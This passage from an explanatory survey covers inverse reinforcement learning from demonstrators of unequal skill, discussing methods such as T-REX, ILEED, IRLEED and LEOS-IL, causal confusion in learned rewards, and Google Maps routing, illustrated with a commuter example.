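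SSRR's learned rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 on three simulated robots, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX's. Part of the difference came from how the two methods produce noisy runs, since D-REX reached 0.88 on the second robot with runs produced SSRR's way. Programs trained on SSRR's rewards scored about three times as high as the average demonstration. However, the researchers picked the best of five learned rewards by comparing them with the true one, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

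SSRR was also tested on a real robot arm, with five mediocre topspin strokes in table tennis as demonstrations. The robot succeeded on 75% of its strokes. On average, the successful strokes were 32% faster than the demonstrations and had more spin.

### When the ranking is right and the reward is wrong

Good and poor performers differ in many ways, and only some of the differences explain why one does better. In many cities, taxis may use bus lanes. If taxi drivers rank above private drivers, the higher-ranked trips take less time and also use more roads with bus lanes. A reward function that favours roads with bus lanes could then rank every trip correctly. A planner using that reward would send private cars to the roads with the most bus lanes, where they would have to queue in the remaining lanes because they can't use the bus lanes.

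Adding more cab drivers and commuters would not correct this, because each new pair contains the same coincidence. Data from a fast private car, or from a cab on a street without bus lanes, would help. The same problem arises with any other difference that accompanies skill, such as a newer car, a better navigation system or a habit of braking gently.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how bad the problem can get in three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They produced runs of differing skill by adding different amounts of random action to an expert program. They used the true reward to label the better run in each pair, then trained a neural network on 52,326 pairs to learn the reward. The table compares programs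 trained on the learned reward with programs trained on the true one.

| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward ranked new runs of the same kind almost perfectly, but programs trained to maximise it did badly. In each task, it scored the bad program above the good one, so the programs' training did not cause the poor results.

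In the feeding task, nearly every run had approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backwards usually brought it closer to the mouth. The network rewarded the backward movement instead of the closeness, and the program moved the spoon past the mouth to behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed in the robot's joints happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards, so the program made the robot fold its arm and spin.

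T-REX can outperform its demonstrators because it extrapolates, but here extrapolation made things worse. A weak accidental trend does little harm among the recorded runs, where speeds are moderate. But a program that maximises the reward searches for the highest score anywhere, so it follows the trend far beyond anything in the data.

Removing irrelevant information, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on the reaching task but did not help with feeding, where the misleading quantity also mattered. Random errors in the rankings often made the resulting programs much worse while barely affecting accuracy on new pairs. T-REX was less affected by such errors in its own tests, so the harm probably depends on the task. Accuracy was generally a poor guide to behaviour. Some reward functions that ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly led to worse behaviour than others that ranked 98.5% correctly.

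Missing information reduced performance the most. When the network could not observe the food, the feeding success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A program trained on the true reward also could not observe the food, yet it succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. Phone records have similar gaps, since they contain the route to school but not whether the child arrived on time.

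*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats these failures as a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a coincidence in its training data. It compares them with a known failure in CoinRun, a video game whose coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level. Programs trained on the game can learn to run right instead of to fetch the coin, and the two behaviors look the same until someone moves the coin.

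Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features matter and collecting new comparisons while the program learns. If someone compares the spinning arm with one that reaches the target, the reward for spinning should soon disappear. Penalising the program for straying from the recorded behaviour, an attempt to solve the problem without new comparisons, made performance worse.

### Labelled failures and newer methods

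The simplest ranking has two ranks, success and failure. Most of what happens in a failed trip also happens in a successful one. Both drivers leave the station and cross the same bridge, so a method that treated everything in the failed trip as bad would learn to avoid the station exit. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson adapted maximum-entropy IRL to demonstrations labelled as successes or failures. According to Brown and colleagues' T-REX paper, the method finds a policy that matches the average features of the successes but not those of the failures. It needs a list of the relevant features in advance.

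Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, combine rankings, failures and direct comparisons in a method called LEOPARD. (This is Jason Brown, not the Daniel Brown of T-REX and D-REX.) The program's own attempts go into the ranking as well, above the failed demonstrations and below the good ones. For each recording i, LEOPARD uses the probability of choosing it over everything ranked below it:

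P(i) = exp(β · R_i) / (exp(β · R_i) + sum of exp(β · R_k) over every k ranked below i)

It adjusts the reward function to make these probabilities as high as possible, trains the program on the result, adds the program's new attempts to the ranking and repeats. If the program finds a trick that earns a high score, the trick enters the ranking below the good demonstrations, and the next version of the reward function should give it a lower score. T-REX and D-REX cannot make this correction because they don't change their reward function once the program starts to practise.

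A drawback is that LEOPARD ranks all the program's attempts below the good demonstrations, even any that are better. This hardly matters when the demonstrators are excellent, as they were in the tests. With a crowd of average drivers, the ranking could limit the program's performance unless direct comparisons outweighed it.

Given a mixture of good demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD clearly beat two other methods on all four simulated tasks. On the running robot task, for example, it scored 5,650 and the better of the other two scored 1,540. Neither of those methods could use the rankings of the demonstrations, and T-REX was not among them.

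Replacing some of the good demonstrations with failed ones lowered the score in two of the four tasks, from 5,020 to 2,870 for the running robot and from 3,000 to 754 for a four-legged one. In the other two tasks, the differences were too uncertain to interpret. The failures came from programs trained to do as badly as possible. People usually fail while trying to succeed, like a visitor who gets lost on the way to the hospital, so their failures might be either more useful or less useful than these.

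The pairwise loss in T-REX is now common well outside robotics, since developers use the same formula to train language models on people's choices between two answers. In learning from demonstrations, T-REX and D-REX are now older standards that newer work tries to improve on. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX for needing someone to supply the ranking and D-REX for starting from demonstrations of similar quality. It adds that noise may not lower performance steadily in more complex tasks. Its method estimates the demonstrators' skill from unlabelled data.

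### One person at different times

Comparing a driver with their own past avoids some of these problems. A year after their first week, a commuter probably has the same car and job, and much the same tastes. If the later trips are better, the difference is more likely to be skill. But other things can change too, such as roadworks, the season or the time the commuter has to be at work.

Brown and colleagues tested the idea by giving T-REX recordings of a program in training, ordered only by date. On most of the simulated robot tasks, this worked about as well as the correct ranking. But the program was trained to raise its score, and people do not improve so reliably.

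Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, use more than the order. They build on a standard model of learning in which the learner works out how good each action is, given how it currently behaves afterwards, and then shifts to a Boltzmann policy based on those values. An observer who knows the learner's policy before and after one such step can work backwards to the reward:

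r(s, a) = (1/β) · [ log P_new(a | s) + γ · D(s, a) ]

Here P_new(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s after the step, and D(s, a) measures how much the step changes the learner's behaviour in the situations that a leads to. (The formula leaves out adjustments that do not affect which policy is best.)

For a single choice, D is zero and only the log-frequency remains, as in the methods that infer stakes from mistakes. For longer trips, D corrects for misleading frequencies. Suppose the commuter used to get lost in the streets beyond a bridge and so avoided the bridge. The frequencies alone make the bridge look bad. But if the commuter has since learned to drive well on the other side, D is large there, and the formula raises the reward for crossing.

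Jacq and colleagues tried their methods on several kinds of learning program and found that an observer who optimises the recovered reward can outperform the learner. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) that the approach relies on the learner improving steadily. Many learning programs do not, and people make mistakes that set them back.

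Ramponi and colleagues assume instead that the learner changes its habits in whatever direction would raise its reward fastest:

change in habits = step size × direction of fastest improvement under r

The observer looks for the reward r that best explains the changes. Suppose the commuter first chooses correctly 62% of the time at both the bridge and the market, and after some practice reaches 70% at the bridge and 66% at the market. The log-odds have risen by 0.36 and 0.17, so this model implies that the stakes at the bridge are about twice as high. The comparison fails if the commuter has practiced more at one place than the other, or if the better road is easier to spot at the bridge.

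An expert with nothing left to improve stops changing, so the method gets no information from them. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a racing circuit, who gets into many kinds of situations, some dangerous, that a trained driver would never enter.

For ordinary drivers, the changes are hard to measure. With 20 commutes in a month, the standard error of the 62% is 11 percentage points, which is more than the whole improvement at the bridge. Detecting that improvement with reasonable confidence would take about 280 trips at each stage, and by then the commuter may have moved on to another stage. Ramponi and colleagues' analysis similarly found that watching more stages does not remove the error from having too few trips in each. An app could pool trips from many newcomers to the same streets, if they wanted the same things and learned at a similar pace. A later method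 in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the recorded behaviour, but it assumes that the observer knows how fast the agent learns.

What can we infer if we know that someone is learning, but not how? Only which action is best, according to the result by Abdel Sadek and colleagues mentioned earlier. It concerns the learner's *regret*, the total reward lost over T choices:

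regret(T) = [r(a\*) − r(a₁)] + … + [r(a\*) − r(a_T)]

where a\* is the best action and a₁ to a_T are the learner's choices. They assume only that the regret per choice shrinks towards zero. A commuter who goes wrong 10 times in the first 100 trips and 100 times in the first 10,000 meets this condition. The commuter would meet it whether the faster road saves one minute or twenty, so the condition does not connect the number of mistakes to what they cost.

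The proof uses an even simpler learner that always takes the same action. This learner has no regret whether that action is the only valuable one or all actions are worth the same, so its behavior is ambiguous in the same way as a perfect expert's.

The best action is much easier to find. At each step, Abdel Sadek and colleagues guess that the learner's last action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. If no single choice can lose more than 1, someone who acts on these guesses loses at most 1 more than the learner in total, or at most 1 more per situation if there are several. This guarantees good behaviour, but it amounts to copying the learner one step behind, so it wouldn't help predict what the learner would do if the best action became unavailable.

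Their method for Boltzmann learners recovers the whole reward, but it doesn't use the learner's improvement as evidence. It pools early and late choices, which leaves two errors, one from the observer's limited sample and one from the learner's early misjudgments. Both shrink as choices accumulate. Jacq and colleagues and Ramponi and colleagues instead infer the reward from the change between early and late choices.

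The result also requires the learner's estimate of every action's value to become accurate eventually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this does not describe people with limited abilities. For example, a driver who settles on a decent road in the first week never learns how good the other roads are, and a longer record of that driver's trips would not reveal it either.

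## Estimating skill when nobody has labelled it

A ranking needs someone to judge who did better. A navigation company usually has no such judge, but it does know which phone each trip came from. Several methods need little more than this information. They compare people's behaviour to simultaneously estimate how skilled each person is and what skilled behaviour looks like. This is difficult because the company would need to know the best routes to grade the drivers, but it is trying to learn those routes from the best drivers.

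### Doctors who disagree

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses a similar circular problem in patient records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the true answer. When several doctors diagnose the same patients, the method starts with a guess at each patient's condition, such as the majority opinion, and counts how often each doctor gives each diagnosis for each condition. It then uses those counts to re-estimate how likely each condition is, relying more on the doctors who now look accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Statisticians call this kind of loop expectation-maximisation, or EM.

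The loop can work because accurate doctors agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose three doctors decide which patients are ill, and each makes independent errors that are equally likely in both directions. If doctors 1 and 2 are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, then

2 · (share of patients they agree on) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) · (2a₂ − 1)

Say doctors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of patients, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so doctor 1 is right 90% of the time, doctor 2 80% and doctor 3 60%. If we weight each doctor's vote by their log-odds of being right, doctor 1 (2.2) outvotes the other two together (1.8).

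But 0.64 has two square roots, and the negative one fits the agreement rates equally well. It makes the doctors right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, so that most of the patients they call ill are healthy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, face the same problem with more than two categories. (This is Yuchen Zhang, not the Zhang of the chess experiments.) The first stage of their method recovers the categories in an arbitrary order, and they determine the order by assuming that raters, on average, give the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. They also point out that the EM loop can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess, and their first stage supplies a better one.

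Researchers still use Dawid and Skene's method as a benchmark when language models grade other models' answers. *AGORA* (2026) reports a newer method that reaches the same accuracy with a fraction of the graded items.

### From answers to actions

Drivers are harder to compare than doctors. They don't all pass the same junctions, one turn determines which junction comes next, and the best policy may itself be a mixture of actions. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adapted the idea to this setting with a method called ILEED. Their model gives person i the policy

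P_i(a | s) = ρ_i · P\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i) / A

where P\* is the best policy, A is the number of available actions and ρ_i is the person's skill, from 0 to 1. In words, the person follows the best policy a share ρ_i of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. A commuter who takes the shortcut on 62% of trips has a ρ of 0.24, guessing on the remaining 76% of trips and guessing correctly on half of those. ILEED searches for the policy and the skill levels that together make the recorded actions most probable. Skill can also vary by situation. In that case ILEED learns which abilities each situation demands and how much of each ability a person has.

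A small example in the paper shows how estimating skill can improve on pooling the data. Two people choose among three options. One picks the first option 80% of the time and the other 40%, and each splits the rest evenly. A policy that copies the pooled data picks the first option 60% of the time, while ILEED can recover the better person's 80%. However, a best policy that picks it 100% of the time fits the data just as well if we assume both people are less skilled. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the data identify the best policy only if we already know which abilities each situation requires, and those abilities overlap across situations, so that a person's skill in one situation limits what it can be in another.

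ILEED avoids the doctors' ambiguity by assuming that nobody does worse than chance (ρ cannot fall below zero). This assumption causes errors when someone makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the cab driver uses the fast road on 95% of trips, while a visitor makes equally many trips and always follows the signs onto the slow one. If the fast road is best, the model gives the cab driver's choices a typical probability of 0.82 and the visitor's 0.5. If the slow road is best, the figures are 0.5 and 1. The second explanation fits better, so ILEED rates the visitor as the expert at this junction. Records from other junctions could correct this if the visitor guessed there and the model gives each person a single skill level.

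### What ILEED gained from knowing who did what

In one simulation, an agent had to complete three tasks in succession. Each of three demonstrators had mastered one task and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. On a scale where 1 is close to perfect, the best demonstrator scored 0.44 and ILEED scored 0.70. Without information about which demonstrator took each action, ILEED scored 0.10, the same as plain imitation of the pooled data. When the demonstrators were equally good at everything, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below the demonstrators' 0.94.

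The results on human data are less clear. Beliaev and colleagues used the six operators' demonstrations of the robomimic nut task. The table compares ILEED's success rates with those of the earlier network with memory.

| Demonstrations from | Network with memory | ILEED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced operators | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 points |
| Adequate operators | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 points |
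| Experienced operators | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 points |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 points |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% | none |

ILEED's advantage is largest when the demonstrations come from two operators of similar skill, and it disappears when all six operators are included. If the advantage came from telling good operators from bad ones, it should be largest in the full group, where skill varies most. Each figure averages only three runs, but the pattern suggests that at least part of the gain has another source. Perhaps the extra allowance for noise helps most when data are scarce.

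ILEED estimated skill better. Beliaev and colleagues applied it to chess endgames with only kings and pawns, using players rated from 1000 to 2000 and sorted by rating into five groups. From the lowest-rated group to the highest, the estimated skill levels were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. The order is correct, although the top two groups are practically tied.

### Separating carelessness from bias

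ILEED allows only for random mistakes. IRLEED, the method by Beliaev and Pedarsani, also allows for consistent ones. As described earlier, it gives each person i a precision β_i and a bias ε_i, which distorts the shared reward. With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, person i acts on the weights θ + ε_i, where θ holds the shared weights. To fit the model, IRLEED compares the average features of each person's recorded trips, f̃_i, with the averages f̄_i that the model predicts for that person. It then adjusts three quantities:

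change in θ ∝ sum over i of β_i · (f̃_i − f̄_i)

change in ε_i ∝ β_i · (f̃_i − f̄_i)

change in β_i ∝ (θ + ε_i) · (f̃_i − f̄_i)

The first line is the maximum-entropy IRL update with each person's contribution weighted by β_i. Once the cab driver's β is ten times the commuter's, a one-minute discrepancy in the cab driver's trips changes the shared reward ten times as much as the same discrepancy in the commuter's.

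Before the first update, each of the original three drivers has a β of 1, no bias and a weight on time of −0.1 per minute. With these values, the model predicts that every driver's trips will average 21.9 minutes. The cab driver's trips average 1.85 minutes less than that, the commuter's match it, and the visitor's average 0.61 minutes more. These differences sum to −1.24, so the weight on time becomes more negative. The third line raises the cab driver's β and lowers the visitor's, because the cab driver did better than predicted, judged by the current weight, and the visitor did worse.

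The second line also changes ε, but the data cannot separate ε from θ. The model's predictions depend only on β_i · (θ + ε_i), so they stay the same if we add an amount to θ and subtract it from every ε_i. The three drivers' records fit a shared weight of −1 per minute with no biases. They fit equally well with a shared weight of +1, meaning everybody really enjoys long trips, if every driver has the same mistaken dislike of them. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of the solutions that maximise their objective, so they cannot guarantee recovering it. They also note that the objective allows the model to learn a shared reward of zero and a separate reward for each person.

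Their remedy is a penalty on the size of the biases. In this example, the penalty selects −1, the answer that requires no biases. In general, it selects the shared reward that requires the smallest biases across the demonstrators, which is a good guess if those biases point in different directions.

### How well IRLEED performs

In a simulated grid world, IRLEED's policies earned 30% more reward on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were biased but precise. The researchers generated these demonstrators with the same formula IRLEED uses to model them, so the test shows the method works when its assumptions hold.

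Two control tasks, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander (the spacecraft game mentioned earlier), were somewhat harder. Each dataset came from three simulated demonstrators. The table gives each method's average reward as a multiple of the best demonstrator's. The pooled method is inverse soft-Q learning, a modern form of IRL that IRLEED builds on. None of the methods could practise the task during training.

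| Task and demonstrators | Average demonstrator | Pooled IRL | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, biased and erratic | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Cartpole, biased but precise | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Lunar Lander, biased and erratic | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Lunar Lander, biased but precise | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all four cases, which feature matching on pooled data cannot do. ILEED fell behind in Lunar Lander, where random mistakes poorly described the biased demonstrators. With good demonstrators, all the methods performed about equally well.

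The only test with human data used two Atari games. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of people.

| Training data | Space Invaders, pooled IRL | Space Invaders, IRLEED | Q\*bert, pooled IRL | Q\*bert, IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| People only | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

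Adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's scores by 18% and 16% and left the pooled method's almost unchanged. The added data did not come from weaker players, since the people averaged 1,801 points in Space Invaders and 17,340 in Q\*bert, against the program's 1,285 and 14,760. Their recordings were hard to learn from because they were screenshots from a web browser, with different colours and a different frame rate. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can combine mismatched sources, which would be useful for phone data, but it provides little evidence about how IRLEED handles unequal skill.

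A test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, did involve demonstrators of unequal skill. The researchers recorded a good program (which scored 3,457), a half-trained one (2,121) and a barely trained one (216). IRLEED did better than pooled IRL when both learned from the mixed recordings, but worse than when it learned from the good program alone.

The grid world is the only environment where Beliaev and Pedarsani examined whether IRLEED had found the right reward. They explain that in complex environments, rewards are hard to interpret and good performance is already a challenge.

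### Guessing who did it

The method in *Imitating the Imperfect*, LEOS-IL, first estimates how well one can guess which demonstrator produced an action. It assumes that all demonstrators draw on the same two policies, one good and one bad, and differ only in how often they use each. Demonstrator i's skill α_i is the share of their records that come from the good policy. Unlike in ILEED, the bad policy can be anything, including a consistent habit.

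Suppose drivers A and B supply 100 records each, and their skill, meaning the share of their records that are good, is 90% for A and 10% for B. A therefore supplied 90 of the 100 good records and 10 of the 100 bad ones. So a record that is certainly good has a 90% chance of having come from A, and one that is certainly bad has a 10% chance. If a record is good with probability x, the chance that it came from A is 0.1 + 0.8x. The same formula gives x when we know the chance that the record came from A. For example, if a classifier with no built-in knowledge of driving gives A a 74% chance of having produced a certain turn, then x is 0.8, and the turn is probably a good one.

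For any number of demonstrators, and with the setting that the researchers use, the formula amounts to

P(i | record) ∝ n_i · [α_i · x + (1 − α_i) · (1 − x)]

where n_i is the number of records from demonstrator i. LEOS-IL trains a network to supply x for every combination of situation and action. The formula turns each x into a guess about the source, and training adjusts the network until the guesses match the true sources as closely as possible. No one has to label an action as good or bad.

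The formula requires the skill levels, which are also unknown, so LEOS-IL uses a loop similar to Dawid and Skene's. It starts with random skill levels between 0.1 and 0.9 and trains the network. It then sets each person's skill to the share of their records that score above 0.5, and repeats. The estimates sometimes collapse to nearly the same value for everyone, and the loop then restarts from new random values. The method also needs some clearly good records and some clearly bad ones.

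In the second stage, a program practises the task in a simulator, with a reward that rises with x. Its early attempts are clumsy, so LEOS-IL gives them to the network as examples of bad behaviour. The network then selects the best records again, correcting some of its earlier errors. LEOS-IL stops this process when the selection stabilises, because by then the program's attempts may be good, and labelling them as bad would make the network less accurate.

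The score measures how typical an action is of the good policy, not how much the action is worth. A program that maximises it could repeat a few high-scoring actions and neglect the rest of the task. *Imitating the Imperfect* proves that the program recovers the best policy only under a condition that rules this out.

### Which behaviour is the good one?

If we replace every α_i with 1 − α_i and every x with 1 − x, the formula above gives the same guesses. So we can't tell whether driver A is skilled 90% of the time and driver B 10%, or the reverse. Comparing demonstrators shows how they differ but not which of them is better. The doctors' agreement rates had the same limitation, and so did the choice frequencies that left the sign of β open.

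An assumption can settle the direction, as it does for the doctors. For instance, we might assume that the more common behaviour is good. But LEOS-IL is also meant for crowds in which nine out of ten records are bad, and there this assumption would treat bad behaviour as good.

LEOS-IL instead has an expert check the labels of a few records and swaps good and bad throughout if most are wrong. The researchers used five queries and found that one worked about as well. They attribute this to the accuracy of the labels, which exceeded 99% when the demonstrators' skills varied widely. With uniformly poor demonstrators, up to 14% of the labels were wrong. At that 14% error rate, one randomly chosen query would lead to the wrong decision about swapping 14% of the time, and a majority of five would do so about 2% of the time.

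Merker and colleagues' robot, which asks about the features it is unsure of, also relies on a little outside information. In their 12-person study, extra demonstrations improved the learned reward on average only if the robot had first named the feature.

One way to estimate skill is to have an expert provide a very small amount of supervision for thousands of records. For drivers, though, the expert would have to judge whether someone else's turn was good, which depends on where that person was going and what they cared about.

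### The two tests of LEOS-IL

The researchers tested LEOS-IL on four simulated robots, with six demonstrators who supplied 5,000 records each. Skill ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in the wide-range test, so half of all records were good, and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the low-skill test, so one in ten was good. The table compares LEOS-IL with GAIL, a standard method that trains a program until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. One version of GAIL trained on only the truly good records, which nobody could pick out in practice, and the other trained on all the records.

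| Test | Robot | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good records only | GAIL, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | Ant | 6,085 | 5,660 | 1,387 |
| | HalfCheetah | 8,751 | 9,278 | 3,036 |
| | Swimmer | 305 | 294 | 77 |
| | Walker2d | 3,959 | 3,703 | 949 |
| Low skill | Ant | 5,932 | 5,542 | 1,440 |
| | HalfCheetah | 7,335 | 9,194 | 3,163 |
| | Swimmer | 195 | 244 | 37 |
| | Walker2d | 2,962 | 3,533 | 738 |

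LEOS-IL scored roughly two to four times as high as the next best method without access to the true labels. ILEED, one of the methods it beat, scored 1,428 on Ant and 17 on Swimmer in the wide-range test. ILEED's model of random mistakes does not suit these demonstrators, and ILEED could not practise in the simulator. The scores also understate what ILEED learned, because they come from the end of training. Its score in the Swimmer test peaked at 345, though picking that moment requires knowing the true reward.

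LEOS-IL's skill estimates were almost exact in the wide-range test, with an average error below 0.004. In the low-skill test, it ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated all their skills. On Ant, for example, it estimated skills of 0.15 to 0.25 instead of 0.05 to 0.15. A likely reason is that the demonstrators were much harder to tell apart. If A's skill is 0.15 and B's is 0.05, a good record comes from A 75% of the time and a bad one 47% of the time, compared with 90% and 10% in the earlier example.

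As a result, between 21% and 57% of the records that LEOS-IL first labelled good in the low-skill test were bad. The second stage reduced this to between 0.1% and 12%. Without the relabelling in that stage, the score on Ant fell from 5,932 to 3,316.

The second stage also relied on outside information, because the researchers set the share of records that LEOS-IL treats as good to the true share. In the low-skill test on Ant, where the true share was 10%, a setting of 15% reduced the score to 3,663 and 20% reduced it to 1,757. A setting of 5% did almost no harm, so a low guess is safer when the true share is unknown.

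The demonstrators also suited the method unusually well, because they differed only in skill. Each was a mixture of records from the same two programs, one fully trained and one from an early stage of training, so they all had the same bad habits. On Ant, the first program scored 6,766 and the second 1,266. Real drivers also differ in where they live, what car they drive and when they travel. A home address would be far more useful than skill to a classifier that has to guess who made a trip. LEOS-IL might then sort trips by neighbourhood, and the expert's answer would only determine which neighbourhood's trips were treated as good driving.

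### Filtering or informing?

Poor demonstrations could be useful in two ways. A method might recognise them and set them aside, in which case it can at best do as well as it would with only the good ones. Or the poor demonstrations might contain information that the good ones lack, so that having both is better than having the good ones alone.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, gives a clear case of the second kind, using language models and other programs that judge which of two answers is better. On four benchmarks with 38 to 174 judges, Li compared keeping the five most accurate judges with keeping them all. Keeping only the top five made the estimated probabilities less accurate on every benchmark, raising the error measure by 19% to 123%.

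If judges make independent errors, the best weight for each vote is the judge's log-odds of being right, as with the doctors. A judge who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85. The second judge is as informative as the first, because we can reverse the verdict. Only a judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero and adds no information.

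But someone has to know that the judge is right 30% of the time and not 70%. Li used the correct answers for half of each benchmark to measure how each judge errs and to calibrate the results. Without that calibration, dropping the weaker judges could improve accuracy. A navigation app has no correct answers to calibrate with, and its users do not all face the same choices.

The LEOS-IL results suggest that the benefit comes mostly from filtering out poor records. In the wide-range test, LEOS-IL did about as well as GAIL trained on the good records alone. The researchers attribute its small lead on three robots to its use of the poor data, but other differences between the two methods could also explain it. In the low-skill test, training on the good records alone worked better for three of the four robots. Good records were scarcer in that test, so if poor records added much, we would expect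 LEOS-IL to have done better there.

The good records were not really scarce, however. The good subset contained 15,000 records in the first test and 3,000 in the second, and on three of the four robots GAIL did almost as well with 3,000 as with 15,000. Poor records had little left to add, so the tests could hardly have shown a benefit from including them. LEOS-IL did need the poor records to find the good ones, because it could do so only by comparing demonstrators who had different shares of each. If all six demonstrators had been perfect, their shares would not have differed.

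With real people, adding inexperienced operators' demonstrations to those of experienced operators raised ILEED's success rate on the nut task from 72.7% to 77.3%. Adding the adequate operators' demonstrations instead also raised it to 77.3%. The amount of additional data apparently mattered more than its quality, perhaps because more data covered more situations.

None of these results concerns the information that would matter most for learning what people value, which is how much is at stake. Poor drivers can reveal this through how often they make mistakes or through a known limit on their losses. ILEED and LEOS-IL cannot use this evidence because their models assume that the rate of bad behaviour does not depend on how serious the consequences are. They treat a wrong turn that wastes a minute the same as one that wastes twenty. IRLEED links mistakes to stakes through the Boltzmann formula,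 but the paper examines the recovered reward only in the grid world.

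## What phone and GPS data have shown

Researchers have tested most methods for handling unequal skill on simulated agents, games and robot arms. Studies of real traffic use far more data but simpler methods, and most pool the drivers' data and learn one reward function for everybody.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. They chose taxi drivers for their skill. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), explains that taxi drivers know the alternative routes well and that average drivers probably choose less efficient routes.

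One driver had driven a taxi for a month and another for 40 years, though all of them had lived in the area for at least 15 years. The researchers pooled the trips and learned a single set of weights, so the model did not account for differences in skill among the drivers.

Given the start and destination of a new trip, the model's top-ranked route covered at least 90% of the driver's route, by distance, on 53% of trips. The route with the shortest estimated time did so on 43%. The model in the companion paper reached 61%, but it had more training data and also used traffic reports, the time of day and a separate weight for every road segment. Even professional drivers therefore often depart from the fastest route, and a learned reward function predicts some of these departures. These figures don't show which departures were mistakes.

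### Ordinary users of Google Maps

Google Maps learned from ordinary users instead. In *Naturalistic Routing Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hartert, Barnes and Abueg (2021) assume that users "in the aggregate, tend to travel on optimal routes", where optimal means whatever the users themselves consider best. This approach pools all users without accounting for who drives well or badly.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the worldwide road network, which they treat as a decision problem with about 200 million situations. Each situation is a point on the map, and each action is a road segment leading out of it, with a reward of zero or less. The trip ends at the destination, where the driver loses no more reward.

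Each road segment keeps the same reward whatever the destination, so a reward function is much more compact than a policy. A reward table needs one entry per segment, while a policy table needs one per segment for every possible destination, which is 200 million times as many. After training, the app only has to look up the stored rewards and search for the route with the highest total. Because it always suggests that route instead of copying the drivers' mixture of choices, it can beat the average driver, much as a majority vote can beat the average voter.

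Maximum-entropy IRL is slow on such a large network because it considers every possible route to the destination. Barnes and colleagues' method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, considers alternatives only for the next H decisions and assumes the best route after that. It begins with an ordinary route search, which gives v₀(s), the total reward of the best route from each point s to the destination. It then repeats two steps H times:

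Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + v_(h−1)(s′)

v_h(s) = log [ sum of exp(Q_h(s, a)) over every a ]

Here a is a segment leading out of s, and s′ is its endpoint. The driver chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q_H(s, a)), the Boltzmann formula again. Training then adjusts the rewards with the same kind of loop as in maximum-entropy IRL.

In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two share their first stretch and then fork. With H = 1, the model uses only the best continuation after each first turn, so each turn gets a probability of 50%. With H = 2, if the fork comes at the next junction, the model counts both branches, so the shared stretch gets a probability of two thirds. With no limit on H, the method becomes maximum-entropy IRL.

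With a horizon of 10, the method trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and gave the most accurate routes. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby roads carefully and the rest of the trip roughly. But the gain in accuracy was tiny (50.3% of car trips matched exactly, compared with 50.1%), so it is weak evidence about how people plan.

The data came from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation mode, with about 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing. The average car trip was 9.7 km and crossed about 100 road segments. The researchers removed trips that contained loops, fitted the map poorly or were unusually long.

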